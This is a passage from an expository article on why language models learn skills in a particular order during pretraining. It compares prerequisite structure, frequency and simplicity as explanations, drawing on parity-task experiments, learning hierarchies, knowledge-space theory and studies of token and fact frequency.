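# Prerequisite structure among skills as an explanation of the order in which language models learn

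## How a language model's learning order is measured

A language model learns some skills early in training, such as copying a string of letters, and others late, such as multi-step arithmetic. One explanation is prerequisite structure, meaning that late skills build on earlier ones and the model cannot learn them, or learns them far more slowly, until it has learned the earlier ones. To test this, researchers first need to measure when a model learns each skill.

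### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. In each training step, an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

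A language model learns grammar and addition without separate lessons in them, because predicting text requires both. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, and continuing a conversation between two physicists takes some physics.

Loss measures prediction error. In the usual version, cross-entropy, the loss on one token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. The training curve shows the average loss over many tokens, which falls as training goes on.

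Researchers often measure training time in tokens, because the amount of text in one training step differs between models. For example, the first training stage of the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Anyone who has it can run it to test what the model could do at that point. The Olmo 3 developers released all of their intermediate checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023) introduced an earlier suite of models built for this kind of research. Every model in the suite was trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then.

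Studies usually test only a sample of the saved checkpoints, and the spacing between them limits how precisely skills can be ordered. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. They were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each came after roughly two and a half times as much text as the one before. This separates early events finely, but more than 2 trillion tokens lie between the last two checkpoints, and two skills learned in that gap appear to be learned at the same time.

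### Dating a skill

A skill here is a kind of task that a model learns from an identifiable part of the training data and on which researchers can measure the model's performance. A skill's acquisition time is the training step or token count at which performance first passes a stated threshold. The learning order is the ranking of skills by acquisition time.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, date skills in this way for 91 small tasks, and count an answer as right only if it matches the expected one exactly. In one task the model must turn "run" into "running". In another it must turn "run" into "RUNNING", which chains the first task with putting a word into capitals. Suppose that five checkpoints of some model gave the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

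| Tokens read (billions) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "run" to "running" | 4% | 31% | 58% | 83% | 94% |
| "run" to "RUNNING" | 0% | 3% | 12% | 47% | 86% |

With a threshold of 50%, the first skill's acquisition time is 80 billion tokens and the second's is 320 billion, so the learning order is "running", then "RUNNING".

These dates are approximate. The first skill crossed 50% accuracy between 40 and 80 billion tokens, and the second between 160 and 320 billion. The dates also depend on the chosen threshold. Raising it to 80% moves the first date to 160 billion tokens, and if two skills' accuracy curves cross, changing the threshold can reverse their order.

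Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models that first trained on an artificial bracket language with models that did not, using BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement. In one pair, the model with the extra training phase led by 2.93 points at step 10,000. But averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, it trailed by 0.28 points, and it led at only two of them.

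A score that is high by chance can put a skill over the threshold too early. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reduces this risk by counting a skill as acquired only when its measure of the skill stays above 0.8 for five evaluations. Liu and colleagues rank all skills that never reach the threshold as tied for last.

### Comparing two orders

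To say how far two models agree on a learning order, researchers use a rank correlation, most often Spearman's, written ρ (rho). Take four skills and two models:

| Skill | Rank in model A | Rank in model B | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Putting a word into capitals | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| "run" to "running" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "run" to "RUNNING" | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For n skills without ties, the formula is

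ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the squared differences add up to 2 and n is 4, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give +1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Skills often tie when checkpoints are sparse. Each tied skill then gets the average of the ranks they share, and the ordinary correlation formula, applied to the ranks, replaces the shortcut above.

How much a high rank correlation means depends on the number of skills compared. Four skills can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those have a correlation of 0.8 or higher with a given model's order, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six. With dozens of skills, chance would almost never produce a correlation that high.

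The coefficient also does not measure how much training each skill takes. If model B needed ten times as many tokens as model A to learn every skill, but learned them in the same order, ρ would still be 1.

The same statistic can relate acquisition time to a property of the skills, such as how often they occur in the training text. If the model learns the most frequent skills first, the correlation between frequency and acquisition time is negative.

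### Parity as a model skill

Skills in ordinary text are awkward to experiment on because it is hard to count how often a model must form the gerund of a verb, for example, in its training data, and harder to identify the component skills involved. Several experiments therefore use parity, an artificial skill whose components the experimenter knows exactly. The task is to determine whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones.

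For example, the strings might have three bits, with the first and third as the chosen set. The string 100 has a single 1 in those positions, so the answer is 1 (odd). The string 101 has two, so the answer is 0 (even). For 011 the answer is 1, since the middle bit does not count. The network is trained only on strings and answers, so it has to learn which bits matter.

This is harder than it sounds because a partly right guess does no better than chance. If a network has found the first bit but missed the third, and answers with the value of the first, it is right whenever the third bit is 0 and wrong whenever it is 1, so it scores 50% over random strings. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state the general result in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Over random strings, the parity of a guessed set has zero correlation with the right answer unless the guessed set is exactly right.

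Most of the training curves from Barak and colleagues showed no visible improvement for a long stretch, and then error fell rapidly. The researchers found that training was strengthening the correct solution in the weights throughout this plateau, rather than searching at random, even though loss and error barely changed. A skill's acquisition time therefore marks when the skill becomes usable, and the learning behind it may have begun much earlier.

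A single dataset can contain many parity skills. In the version that Michaud and colleagues built, each input begins with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on and indicates which of 500 tasks to perform. The remaining 100 bits are random, and each task uses its own set of three of them. The experimenters fix in advance how often each task appears, and they make some tasks much more common than others. They could also make a task harder or easier by changing the number of bits in its set. Other experiments feed the answer of one parity task into another, so that the first skill is part of the second.

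### What a smooth loss curve hides

The loss on each of these 500 tasks stays flat and then drops. The drops come at different times, so the total loss, which averages over them, declines smoothly. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 two-bit parity tasks and found that the fall in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median task. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the network was improving steadily at everything.

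Researchers can plot each parity task separately because they know the list of tasks, but nobody has such a list for ordinary text. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to recover one from the training run. They first tested this on a small network of 9 million weights that learned to add two three-digit numbers. The answer has four digits, and each digit position has its own loss curve. Carrying a one from the column to the right is another skill, and it applies across positions.

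They first grouped the answer digits by the shape of their loss curves. This recovered the digit positions fairly well but did not identify carrying at all. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one. The method struggles because a single digit can depend on several skills, so its loss curve combines several drops.

The remedy, which they call POLCA, splits the curve of each example further. Between two checkpoints the weights move by some amount Δθ, a vector with one entry per weight. Pick a direction b in the space of all possible weight settings. The part of the change in loss on example x that comes from movement along b is approximately

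⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ × ⟨b, Δθ⟩,

that is, how steeply the loss on x slopes in that direction, times how far the weights moved in it. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.) Summing these parts over training gives each example a separate loss curve for every direction. For their directions Kangaslahti and colleagues took those in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive checkpoints.

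Grouping examples by these finer curves revealed the skill of carrying, with 97% of the digits in the best group involving a carry. In 35.5% of the groups, the turning point came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already flattened out. None of the groups based on the ordinary loss had a turning point that late.

The 35.5% figure calls for some caution because the criterion picks the step at which a curve bends most, and even a gradual curve has such a step. The share also depends heavily on the directions used. With random directions it fell to 3.1%, although the best group was still 90% carries. The recovery of carrying, a skill the experimenters could check independently, is the firmer result.

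A second experiment trained a network of 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. The method found groups that share a grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups changed abruptly while the ordinary loss on the same examples stayed smooth. Both networks are tiny by present standards. The method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect both to be obstacles for larger models. Most work on large models instead tests a list of skills chosen in advance, so it doesn't measure when a model learns a skill left off the list.

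### Three explanations for one order

There are three competing explanations for the order in which a language model learns skills. One is that the model learns frequent skills first because it gets more practice at them. Another is that it learns simple skills first because they take less training. The third, prerequisite structure, is that a skill comes late because the model must first learn other skills it depends on.

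The invented example fits all three explanations. English text surely contains "running" far more often than "RUNNING". Producing the lower-case form takes one operation, producing the capitals takes two, and the first task is a component of the second. Each explanation predicts the order in the table, so observing that order, even in a hundred models with a rank correlation near 1, gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

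Full learning curves, like rankings, do not show whether one skill depends on another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rarer task began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common one, and it took about twice as long overall, not the ten times as long that the difference in frequency would suggest. The curves look as they would if the rarer task depended on the common one, although it did not. The same sequence appeared in a different setup, where one task did depend on another. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to change the training, for instance by making the rare task common, or by withholding the first task and seeing whether the network still learns the second.

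## What it means for one skill to be a prerequisite of another

Turning "run" into "RUNNING" chains two skills, forming "running" and writing a word in capitals. Calling those two skills prerequisites can have four meanings, and each meaning needs its own test. In the table, A is the supposed prerequisite and B is the skill that depends on it.

| Relation | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| By design | The person who defined task B built it out of task A | Read the definition of the task |
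| In execution | The trained model uses its answer to A when it does B | Supply or corrupt the answer to A and see whether performance on B changes |
| Facilitation | Learning A reduces the training that B needs | Train one copy of the model with A and one without, and compare how long B takes |
| Strict necessity | The given model, on the given data, cannot acquire B before A | Withhold A and see whether the model ever acquires B |

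A is a facilitating skill for B if facilitation holds, and a strict prerequisite if strict necessity holds. Only strict necessity fixes the learning order, because under the other relations a model can still learn B first.

Researchers rarely say which relation they mean by "prerequisite". *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) builds composite tasks by drawing several skills at random from a list and asking a model for, say, two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a logical deduction. It also quotes a definition that describes facilitation, taken from Skill-It, a method for choosing training data: one skill is a prerequisite of another if learning the first reduces the training the second takes. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* (Le and Abel, 2025) uses the word for links that experts have drawn in a European catalogue of occupations and skills.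 One entry lists staff management as a prerequisite for supervising correctional procedures. These links record judgements about jobs and are not based on tests of what a learner can acquire first.

### Composite tasks and direct routes

The function x⁸ is squaring done three times, so 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. Minniti and colleagues use it to show why a model can learn a skill late even if every training example requires it. Producing x⁸ directly may be much harder than learning to square and then repeating the operation.

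But if the inputs are only the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a network can memorise the ten values of x⁸ and never square anything, so dependence by design does not imply dependence in execution. Another copy of the network, also trained on squaring, might learn x⁸ sooner and compute it by squaring three times. In that copy, squaring facilitates x⁸ and the network uses it in execution. Squaring is still not a strict prerequisite, because the first copy learned x⁸ without it.

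Over a wide range of inputs, a model can no longer rely on memorising, and the component skills matter much more. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) analyses functions that stack one quadratic on another, and shows that a network can learn them one quadratic at a time. The network first fits a rough approximation of degree 4, then uses those features to fit one of degree 8. Learning the function this way is efficient, though there may be other ways to learn it.

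*The staircase property* (2021) comes closer to strict necessity. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of k bits is their product. When k is large, a network cannot efficiently learn the product x₁x₂…xₖ by itself. It can efficiently learn the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…xₖ,

even though the hard product is still there as the last term. As *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) explains, the network can learn the easy term x₁ first, and learning easier parts can then speed up the harder ones. The same work found this progression in networks that learned to solve visual puzzles, including mazes.

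"Cannot" here means "cannot in a feasible amount of training". Every experiment has a similar limit, since a model that fails to acquire B without A might have acquired it in a run ten times as long. If A cuts the training needed for B from a quadrillion tokens to a trillion, A is in principle only a facilitating skill, but it is a strict prerequisite for anyone who can't train on a quadrillion tokens.

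Whether one skill is strictly necessary for another also depends on the data. Minniti and colleagues built parity tasks in which a "child" task combines the answer to a "parent" task with one further parity. The networks learned the parents first when the child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as the parents, but learned most of the children first when they came up five times as often. The tasks were the same in both cases, so their design did not make the parent a strict prerequisite. In the child-first case, the loss curve also fitted better with the assumption that the network learned each task directly. This suggests that the trained network works out the child's answer without first working out the parent's, although a loss curve is only indirect evidence of what a network computes.

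### Memorised answers, mutual help and hidden components

A child who has memorised the multiplication table can answer "7 × 8" without being able to add. The educational psychologist Robert Gagné (1985) distinguishes verbal information, or "knowing that", from intellectual skill, and this child has only the information. Whether addition is a prerequisite therefore depends on how the examiner tests multiplication. A child can memorise the table, but not the answers to all 81 million multiplications of one four-digit number by another. A language model whose training text included the test questions may likewise answer them without having the prerequisite skill. A claim that skill A is a prerequisite of skill B is therefore worth testing only if the test for B uses problems that the model has not seen.

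Two skills can also help each other. Reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. But two skills cannot each be strictly necessary for the other if a learner acquires skills one at a time, because neither could come first. *Backward Feature Correction* describes mutual help inside a network, where training the lower and higher layers together improves what the lower layers have learned. Mutual help makes the order in which skills are acquired harder to interpret. A rough version of skill A, still below the threshold for counting as acquired, may help the model learn skill B, and practice at B may then lift A over the threshold. The checkpoints would show B being acquired first, even though A had helped the model learn it.

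In other cases, one task helps with another because both contain a skill that nobody has identified. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined its own parity with one parity common to all of them. The loss on one such task fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own parity, and fell again when it learned the common one. An experimenter who knew of only two of these tasks might find that training on one speeds up learning the other. The speedup would be real, even though neither task is a component of the other and the network need not use the answer to one to do the other. To detect this, the experimenter would have to find the common parity and teach it alone. If that helps as much as training on the whole first task did, the first task helped only because it contained the common parity.

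### Learning hierarchies

Educational researchers met these problems decades before language models existed. Gagné defined a learning hierarchy as an ordered set of intellectual skills in which the lower skills make the higher ones easier to learn, an effect called positive transfer. Phillips's *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences* reviews attempts to validate such hierarchies. In 1963 Gagné hypothesised that prerequisites were strictly necessary, so that a learner who had failed any topic supporting a new one could not learn it. By 1968 he described a hierarchy as the order with the greatest expected transfer across a sample of learners, which requires prerequisites only to facilitate later learning.

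The early evidence came from transfer experiments. In 1961, Gagné and Paradise gave learners a programmed course in solving linear equations and tested them on each component skill immediately afterwards. Learners who had the relevant lower skills showed high transfer to the next skill up, while those who lacked them showed very little.

To decide whether a hierarchy was valid, Gagné counted passes and failures for each pair of neighbouring skills. His ratio was

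P = (passed both + failed both) / (passed both + failed both + passed only the higher).

A learner who passes only the higher skill contradicts the hierarchy. The formula leaves out learners who pass only the lower skill, because they may have been taught the next step poorly. Gagné accepted a pair if P was at least 0.90.

Unrelated skills can also meet this criterion. In another invented example, 100 children take tests in spelling and long division. Sixty pass both, 30 fail both, 5 pass only spelling and 5 pass only division. P is 90/95, or 0.95, whichever skill is treated as the lower one, so by this method each skill would be a prerequisite of the other. Researchers at the American Association for the Advancement of Science proposed other ratios, including a stricter one that leaves out children who fail both tests. In this example it is 60/65, or 0.92, in both directions.

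Phillips and Kane (1974) demonstrated the problem with real children in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*. They arranged 33 addition skills in a logical order and then in a largely random one, shuffling the easier half and the harder half separately. Each version went to 111 children in grades 3 to 6. P averaged 0.97 for the logical order and 0.96 for the shuffled one, and all but three of the 32 neighbouring pairs in the shuffled order met Gagné's standard. A shuffled order can score this high because children who have mastered all of the skills or none of them fit any order.

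Checkpoints have the same weakness. The earliest fail nearly every test and the latest pass nearly every test, so both would count as support for any hierarchy. Only checkpoints that have one of two skills but not the other help show which comes first.

Phillips also describes a more rigorous design, which White proposed in 1973. The researcher teaches the skills to different groups, one group for each possible order, and compares the results. Three skills need six groups, but ten would need 3,628,800. The design also works best with learners who have none of the skills yet, and schoolchildren have usually picked up some. With language models, an experimenter can avoid this second difficulty by starting each order from an identical untrained network, but the number of orders grows just as fast.

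Experiments that compared only a few orders mostly favoured facilitation. In several studies that Phillips cites, learners who followed a hierarchy finished sooner or made fewer errors than learners given the same material in scrambled order. But other studies found little difference, and Miller concluded in a 1969 summary that learners could master the subtasks even from randomly ordered material, though a logical order was the most efficient overall.

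### Knowledge spaces

A separate line of work gives the idea a precise form. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, set out a theory that they began in 1985. A knowledge state is the set of skills that a learner has mastered. A knowledge structure is a pair (Q, 𝒦), where Q is the set of all skills in a subject and 𝒦 is the collection of permitted states, which must include the empty set and Q itself. Write 𝒦_A for the permitted states that contain A. Then

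A precedes B if and only if 𝒦_A ⊇ 𝒦_B.

Every permitted state that contains B also contains A, so no learner masters B without A. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026), which applies the theory to recommending places to visit, calls this the surmise relation. An examiner who sees that a learner has mastered B can infer that the learner has also mastered A.

Let C stand for putting a word into capitals, G for "run" to "running", and R for "run" to "RUNNING". Three skills form eight possible sets. If C and G are both strict prerequisites of R, five of these are permitted:

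∅, {C}, {G}, {C, G}, {C, G, R}.

The only state that contains R also contains C and G, so both precede R. Neither C nor G precedes the other, because each occurs alone. A model that gains one skill at a time can therefore learn them in only two orders, C–G–R and G–C–R.

Suppose that a model can learn the capital ending "-NING" from headlines without learning to capitalise words in general. That adds the state {G, R}, and C no longer precedes R. If {C, R} is also possible, a model needs either C or G before it can learn R, but neither is a strict prerequisite.

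Such alternatives occur in practice. Doignon and Falmagne give a ten-skill structure drawn from the algebra course in ALEKS, a teaching system based on their theory. Every state in this structure that contains integer addition also contains either finding equivalent fractions or multiplying a decimal by a whole number. Adding integers uses neither skill, so the most likely reason for the pattern is the order in which schools teach these topics.

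The main difficulty in using the theory to explain learning is that a state may be missing from the data either because learners cannot reach it or because nobody taught the skills in that order. The structure can still be very useful to a teacher. When ALEKS students tried a skill that the structure put within their immediate reach, they succeeded with a probability of about 0.93. The structure therefore predicts well for students from ordinary schooling, but this result does not show what would happen under a very different curriculum.

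The formal relation also allows two skills to precede each other, if they appear in exactly the same permitted states. Two skills that a language model acquires between the same pair of checkpoints would appear to be related in this way. Because tests are noisy, one learner who appears to have B but not A does not refute the claim that A is a prerequisite of B. The standard probabilistic version of the theory, which *Exploration Space Theory* summarises, gives each skill a rate of false passes and a rate of false failures.

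### Testing execution in a finished model

Dependence in execution is much easier to test than facilitation or strict necessity, because the experimenter needs only a trained model. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested it in 12 models that take images and video as well as text. A model that fails to put several views of a scene in the right order may be unable to reason about time, or may have inferred the camera's position incorrectly. To tell such causes apart, the researchers split ten composite tasks into 46 smaller ones and mapped which depended on which. They then gave the models prompts with a correct intermediate answer, a wrong one, or none.

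In one example, supplying the answer to a single component raised accuracy on the final task from 0.27 to 0.65. As a share of the failures that it repaired, this is

(0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.52.

The model scored lower on another component than on that one when each was tested alone, so a low score on a component is a poor guide to how much it limits performance on the composite. Across the benchmark, correct intermediate answers removed 54% of the errors on tasks the researchers class as cognitive, raising average accuracy from 0.41 to 0.72. On spatial tasks, accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.67.

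Wrong intermediate answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial tasks, but 10 of the 12 did better on cognitive tasks with wrong answers than with none. Each answer came with its question, which may have pointed the model to a useful step even when the answer was wrong. The question could also explain part of the improvement from correct answers, so comparing correct answers with wrong ones is a better test of whether the model uses an answer's content than comparing correct answers with none.

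Even that comparison shows only that a model can use an intermediate answer someone gives it. Without help, the model might not work out that answer. To check whether it does, researchers have to change the network's internal activity while it does the composite task.

The test also doesn't show how the models learned, because all 12 had finished training before it began. A model that uses A to do B may have learned both together from examples of B. It might have learned to do B without A if its training data had lacked A. A skill can also be essential for learning another skill but play no part in performing it once it is learned. For example, a child may learn to add by counting on fingers and later remember the sums.

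### The prerequisite explanation, premise by premise

The claim that a skill comes late because of its prerequisites combines several of these relations into one argument:

1. The model uses A to do B.
2. Having A lowers the cost of learning B.
3. A is available earlier than B.
4. Therefore B is late because of A.

The design of a task gives a reason to expect that the model uses A, but direct evidence has to come from the execution test or from intervening inside the network. The conditional complexity of B is how hard B is to learn given what the model has already learned. Testing whether A reduces it requires at least two training runs that differ in A and have the same data for B. The run without A also needs a comparable amount of other training. Otherwise, the run with A may do better only because it has had more training overall. Checkpoints can show that the model learned A before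 B, within the limits of their spacing and the chosen threshold.

All three premises can be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose that an experimenter trains the same model three times and gets these acquisition times, in billions of tokens (the numbers are invented):

| Training run | A acquired | B acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 320 |
| A withheld | never | 900 |
| A in place from the start | 0 | 290 |

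Withholding A delays B by 580 billion tokens, so A is a powerful facilitating skill. But having A from the start brings B forward by only 30 billion tokens. Waiting for A explains little of why the model learns B at 320 billion tokens, because the model learned A early and still took a long time to learn B. If the model had learned A only at 250 billion tokens, the wait for A could have explained most of the delay.

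The conclusion therefore needs separate evidence from a training run in which the model learns A earlier or later while the data for B stay the same. Even if A were a strict prerequisite, meaning that B never appeared without it, that would determine the order of the two skills but not the length of the delay between them. In the invented example, most of the delay must have some other cause, such as how rarely B comes up in the training data.

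## Frequency as the explanation of learning order

Suppose a network must learn two unrelated and equally hard skills. One training example in 10 requires the first skill, and one in 1,000 requires the second. The frequency account predicts that the network will learn the first skill sooner. In its pure form, the account predicts that a model will learn any set of independent, equally hard skills from highest demand to lowest, where demand is the share of training examples that require a skill.

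The way networks train makes this explanation plausible. Each training step adjusts the weights by an average over a batch of examples. In a batch of 20,000, about 2,000 examples push the weights towards the first skill and about 20 push them towards the second. The push towards the second skill is a hundredth as strong, so if the network learns the first skill in 1,000 steps, it should need 100,000 to learn the second.

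### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues built a theory of training on this idea. They wanted to reconcile two observations about language models. Average loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, roughly as a power law, which means in proportion to a fixed power of their size. Particular abilities, though, can appear abruptly. Their quantization model makes three assumptions:

1. Prediction draws on a large number of discrete skills, called quanta, and a model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
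2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which the data require the quanta follow a power law.

Number the quanta from the most to the least frequent, and let pₖ be the share of examples that require the kth. The third assumption is then

pₖ = 1 / (Z k^(α+1)),

where α is a positive number that controls how steeply frequency falls, and Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that each example requires exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

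Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

The last bracket is the share of examples whose quantum the network still lacks. Replacing that sum with an integral from n upwards gives

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) / (αZ n^α).

The excess loss, the loss above the floor a, therefore follows a smooth power law in n, even though the network gains each quantum all at once. If α is 1, doubling the number of quanta halves the excess loss. For language models, α would have to be much smaller. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, α has the same value, and doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the excess loss.

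The second assumption ranks quanta by usefulness, which is the same as ranking them by frequency only because every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount, b − a, each time it applies. A quantum that reduced the loss by ten bits per use would lower the average loss as much as one that applied ten times as often and reduced it by one bit per use.

Michaud and colleagues also extend the theory to limited data by assuming that a network can learn a quantum only if the training set contains some minimum number of examples that require it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this to models trained on the same text several times. Repeated passes add no new examples, so the amount of distinct text limits how many rare skills a model can learn.

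### Parity tasks that fit the assumptions

The 500 three-bit parity tasks described earlier satisfy these assumptions by construction, and knowing the answer to one task doesn't help with another. Michaud and colleagues set α to 0.4, which makes the most common task about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. A task that made up 1 in 10 examples would rank between the second and third most common, and one that made up 1 in 1,000 would rank about 65th. A network that learned strictly in order of frequency would therefore learn about 60 other tasks between the two skills in the opening example.

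The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, but the rare ones took less extra time than the theory predicts. Michaud and colleagues expected learning time to be proportional to 1/p, where p is the task's frequency, but measured something closer to 1/p^0.81. At that rate, a task that is 100 times rarer takes about 42 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times.

The optimisation algorithm may explain the difference. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues point out that 1/p makes sense only for plain stochastic gradient descent, in which the signal for learning a skill is proportional to its frequency. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients and so can partly make up for a weak signal. If a network learned tasks strictly one after another at a steady pace, the time to reach the nth task would grow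 only in proportion to n. Frequency could then still determine the order of learning, but not the length of the delays.

Frequency does not perfectly predict even the order of learning. In the 64 two-bit parity tasks of Minniti and colleagues, the rank correlation between frequency and acquisition time was −0.80. The tasks were independent and equally complex, so neither prerequisites nor complexity can explain why the correlation was not −1. Chance, such as the random starting weights, probably changed the order of tasks with similar frequencies. An imperfect correlation between frequency and learning order in a language model therefore does not prove that the order has a second systematic cause.

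### An exact solution

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with equations simple enough to solve. Their model has each skill built in as a function gₖ, which gives the correct answer, +1 or −1, on inputs that belong to task k and 0 on all others. The model's output is

f(x) = a₁b₁g₁(x) + a₂b₂g₂(x) + …

Training only has to adjust the numbers aₖ and bₖ. Their product is the strength of skill k, written Rₖ, which starts near 0 and should reach 1 (taking 1 as the target for simplicity). No input belongs to two tasks, so each skill's strength changes independently of the others. After training for time T at learning rate η, it is

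Rₖ(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/Rₖ(0) − 1) e^(−2ηpₖT)).

This is an S-shaped curve. The strength grows slowly at first, because the adjustment to aₖ is proportional to bₖ and the adjustment to bₖ is proportional to aₖ, and both start small. Frequency appears in the formula only as a multiplier of time. Skills with the same starting strength therefore all follow one curve, stretched by different amounts, and each reaches half strength at

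T = ln(1/Rₖ(0) − 1) / (2ηpₖ).

For the two skills in the opening example, the ratio of these times is exactly 100.

A real network has to discover each parity function, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by fitting one constant, a 22-fold slowdown, to a two-layer network trained on a single skill. With that constant fixed, the formula predicted when the same kind of network would begin to learn each of five skills of different frequency under plain stochastic gradient descent. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, because its neurons improved at different rates. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the starting times were also inversely proportional to frequency.

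A similar fit for the amount of data suggested that the two-layer network needed about 800 examples of any one skill. It would therefore need 8,000 training examples in total if one in 10 requires the skill, and 800,000 if one in 1,000 does.

These results show that frequency alone can produce a staggered learning order when skills are independent. Both models assume this independence, so their results are not evidence that the skills in ordinary text are independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchical dependency graph might be a more sensible way to arrange quanta. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues likewise object that the theory adds up the contributions of separate skills and leaves their dependencies largely unexplored.

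### Word and fact counts in language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in ordinary text by grouping 10,000 tokens by how similarly training on them would change the weights of a small Pythia model. Some groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. But the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave about 1.1 on parity tasks whose true exponent was 1.4, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most tokens require several quanta.

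Counting words or facts in the training text gives more direct evidence. Chang and Bergen (2022) found that the language models of the time depended far more on word frequency than children do when learning words. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a validation set and took its midpoint as the time at which the model learned that token. On average, the model learned more frequent tokens earlier, across the whole range of frequencies apart from small fluctuations.

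In the same analysis, the model learned tokens later when predicting them required more preceding text, and it learned code later than books or general web pages. Wang and colleagues plotted each of these properties separately, so their results do not show how much of the frequency effect would remain among tokens that need equally long contexts.

On average, how often a fact appears in the training data is strongly related to whether a model recalls it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the object of each fact, such as France and Paris. After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, the logarithm of this count was only weakly correlated with the probability that the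 model recalled the fact. The correlation was 0.95 by 30,000 steps and 0.93 at 400,000 steps.

Predicting whether the model will recall an individual fact is harder. The researchers also used a simple cut-off, predicting that the model would recall a fact if enough documents mentioned it. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which predicted the result correctly for 82% of facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

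*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a stricter test, because its predictions used only counts available before training. The counts measured how strongly single words, pairs and triples of words in the training text favoured the correct answer. For three Pythia models, they explained between 77.5% and 79.2% of the variation in how far the models favoured correct answers over the course of training. The formula used for the predictions had not been fitted to the facts in this test. In the two smaller models, influence shifted from single-word counts to pairs and triples as training went on. This is good evidence that corpus statistics predict the timing of learning, but triples are rarer and more complex than single words, so the shift also fits the simplicity account.

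A total count also leaves out when each fact appears in training. *LMEnt* (2025) divides training into intervals of 20,000 steps and compares facts that occurred equally often within an interval. The share that models learned still varied between intervals, and was highest in the last one, when the learning rate was lowest. Because models can also forget facts, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of how many times the model has encountered a fact, rather than trying to identify when the model learned it.

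### Which count matters

The exact string "2534 + 7261 =" may never occur in a model's training text. If frequency means how often an exact string occurs, the pure frequency account predicts that the model will never learn to complete this one. But the text surely contains many other sums, and a model that has learned to add can complete this one too. A defender of the frequency account can therefore reply that we should count the examples that require the same computation, whatever strings they contain.

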